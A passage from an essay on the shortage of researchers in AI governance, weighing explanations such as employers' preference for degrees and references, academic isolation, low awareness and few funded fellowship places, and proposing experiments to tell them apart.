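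He now thought he had been wrong. Organisations might know his work well and be happy to break with convention, but still worry about looking unserious if they hired or publicly collaborated with someone without a degree. He thought this worry was often reasonable, since these organisations have to impress outsiders who care about degrees. Other employers cared about credentials for no good reason, and he had found more of them in AI governance than he expected. He advised people against leaving college to do more good unless they had a great plan.

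He warned that his evidence was "pretty weak" and consisted of impressions from a few experiences. He had enjoyed working at AI Impacts and said the complaint wasn't about them. He didn't say that any particular organisation had rejected him for lack of a degree. But by his own definition he was surely at the frontier of at least one of the four areas, so if he is right about the employers, reaching the frontier isn't enough to get a job with them.

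Other evidence suggests that degrees aren't what employers care about most. The people MATS interviewed gave more weight to having worked with a candidate, or to a strong recommendation from a colleague they trusted, than to credentials, interviews or even publications. In its August 2026 call for research fellows, GovAI asks for "a demonstrated ability to produce impactful research" and welcomes a wide range of backgrounds. IAPS's 2026 AI Policy Fellows include Michael Endrias, a law student, and Calvin Duff, who spent ten years in the British Foreign Office and had just completed a fellowship at GovAI.

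However, being open to many backgrounds doesn't mean being open to people without a degree. An American law student like Endrias, for example, will normally already have a bachelor's degree.

Even if Stein-Perlman is right, the preference for degrees can't explain much of the shortage, because most people who might take up AI policy have been to college. The preference for references could matter more. A lawyer in a city with no AI safety organisations may have an excellent degree but no way to get a recommendation that anyone in the field would recognise. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who recently chose members for a new team, told Transformer that it was much easier to take someone he already knew than to vet "a random person from the internet". A commenter on *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* argued that recruiters who aren't sure what a good candidate looks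 like avoid risk and favour people they know.

Some of MATS's interviewees suggested ways around this. One was for mentors to fill in a standard assessment of each fellow, because academic references are useless when, as one interviewee put it, every professor calls their students brilliant. Another was a four-week work trial, which would let organisations try out four or five times as many people. But these changes would mostly help people who had already reached a fellowship or a trial.

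### Distance from universities

Universities employ most of the people who know how to do research on law, politics and economics. If even a small proportion of them spent 300 hours on AI policy, the field would be many times larger. Transformer's article, which is mostly about technical safety, suggests several reasons why this hasn't happened.

Concern for their reputation is one reason people stay away. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, says that until quite recently most academics dismissed people who worried about existential risk from AI as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, a researcher at Harvard, compares their suspicion to how people feel about someone trying to recruit them to a religion. A young economist without a permanent post would have good reason not to be associated with people who worry about this risk, even if she found their arguments convincing.

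Another obstacle is that the field doesn't publish where universities look. Many researchers put their work on preprint servers or on LessWrong. In 2023 Krueger listed the reasons that AI safety researchers outside academia gave him for avoiding the usual machine learning venues: everyone they wanted to talk to was already working with them, they didn't know how to write such papers, they were too busy, and nobody wanted to write them. An academic who needs peer-reviewed articles to get promoted would gain little from joining these discussions, and might not know they exist.

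The isolation may also make the frontier look closer than it is. Researchers in natural language processing have complained that newcomers to interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, don't engage with mainstream academic work and so rediscover methods that already exist. Something similar could easily happen in AI policy. If its researchers ignored what scholars have learned about regulating drugs or aviation, a newcomer could read everything the field considered important in 100 hours, but those scholars would already know some of the field's new ideas.

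Researchers defend their habits mainly as faster. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, points out that even the fastest conferences take about three months to publish a paper, which is a very long time in AI. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that someone who expects AI to take off within two years may not want to spend time writing.

This is a good argument for publishing quickly, and it applies to policy as well. Markus Anderljung of GovAI was a vice-chair in the drafting of the EU's code of practice for AI companies, and advice on the code would have been of little use after the text was final. But researchers could post a paper straight away and submit it to a journal later. GovAI says its research fellows have published in leading journals, so it is possible to do both. People also say that everyone they want to talk to already works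 with them, which is a reason unrelated to speed.

The stigma seems to be fading. Saphra now calls AI safety a "super, super hot topic" and says that academia has no shortage of students who want to work on it. Stigma therefore explains the shortage of people in 2015 or 2020 better than it explains any shortage today. Promotion is probably still a problem, which one could measure by checking how often universities hire or promote people whose main publications are on AI governance.

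### Whether people know and care

Perhaps most people who could do this work have never heard of it, or have heard of it and aren't interested. This is less plausible now that applications to GovAI have nearly doubled in a year and, as Transformer reports, applications to MATS have risen about twentyfold in three years. But applicants already know about the field, and the figures don't show how many experienced lawyers or economists have heard of it. Jenny Marron, the director of IAPS, writes that over half of Americans now use AI tools, but that only a small proportion pay attention to frontier AI development.

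People can also think a problem is extremely important and still not work on it. In *(Even) More Early-Career EAs Should Try AI Safety Technical Research*, tlevin (2022) described this among effective altruists, members of a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good. Many agreed that AI was the most important problem and had the mathematical ability to work on it, but hadn't seriously tried technical research. tlevin estimated that only 100 to 200 people were doing it full-time. At a conference in Boston, 89 of about 970 attendees had listed it as an area of expertise, but when tlevin checked the first five alphabetically, four were undergraduates and one was a doctoral student.

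tlevin's explanation was that people choose careers largely on the basis of identity and status. They compare themselves with the researchers they meet and decide that they aren't clever enough, when sometimes all they lack is a vocabulary they could learn in a couple of weeks. Then they settle on something they are already good at.

This may be right about technical research, but it is a much weaker explanation for the four areas. The people tlevin had in mind told themselves they could at least keep up in discussions of policy and philosophy. If so, their lack of confidence should have led them towards AI policy and macrostrategy. tlevin later withdrew the post's conclusion and, in May 2023, recommended AI governance to most early-career effective altruists.

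The time it takes to try the work shouldn't have put such people off either. In the comments, Todd calculated that delaying a career by a year reduces its total impact by 6.6%. He assumed that each year there was a 5% chance that advanced AI would arrive and make further work pointless, and that people become much more productive as their careers progress. At that rate, 300 hours of full-time reading would reduce a career's impact by about 1%, which is a small loss for finding out whether one is suited to the work.

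A survey could settle most of this by asking a random sample of, say, law lecturers and recent economics graduates whether they had heard of the main questions in AI governance, whether they thought them important, whether they had considered working on them and, if so, what had stopped them. Advertising should help if most had never heard of the questions, but if most had considered the work and found no job, it would only increase the number of people applying for the same jobs.

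### Telling the explanations apart

A lack of awareness or interest limits how many people learn the field, while a lack of money, supervisors or degrees limits how many can get jobs in it. But the number of jobs also affects how many people bother to learn. If every GovAI applicant in 2025 had first read for 300 hours, they would have read for a total of about 67,000 hours for each place, over six times as long as Stein-Perlman thought it takes to reach the frontier in a normal field. Few of them can have read that much, but the odds of getting a place still help to explain why a sensible person might not spend two months reading about AI policy, even if that would be enough to reach the frontier.

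A few fairly cheap experiments would help to separate the explanations.

| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Too few paid places | Fund places for people on the waiting lists | They do about as well as the people who got in |
| Too few supervisors | Give some mentors twice as many fellows | The fellows' work gets noticeably worse |
| Pay is too low | Advertise some senior posts at double the salary | Experienced people apply who otherwise wouldn't |
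| Employers want degrees | Hide education from half of the reviewers | Those reviewers choose more people without degrees |
| Employers want references | Offer work trials to strangers with no contacts | Many do well enough for the employer to hire them |
| Too few people know | Advertise at randomly chosen law schools | Strong applications rise at those schools |

For beginners, the evidence points most clearly to a shortage of places with a supervisor and a salary. For experienced people, it points to pay and perhaps a lack of awareness, because employers struggle to find them. The evidence is weaker for 2023, when Stein-Perlman asked his question, because the best figures on applicants and hiring are from later years.

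GovAI's rapid growth may provide a partial test of whether a shortage of places kept capable people out. If about 60% of the 81 fellows from 2025 have longer-term roles in AI governance a year later, as earlier alumni did, GovAI was probably turning away capable people when it had only 36 places. If the proportion falls, the extra fellows may have been weaker, or there may not have been enough jobs for them. Mentors' ratings could help show which, because a shortage of jobs wouldn't make the fellows' research worse.
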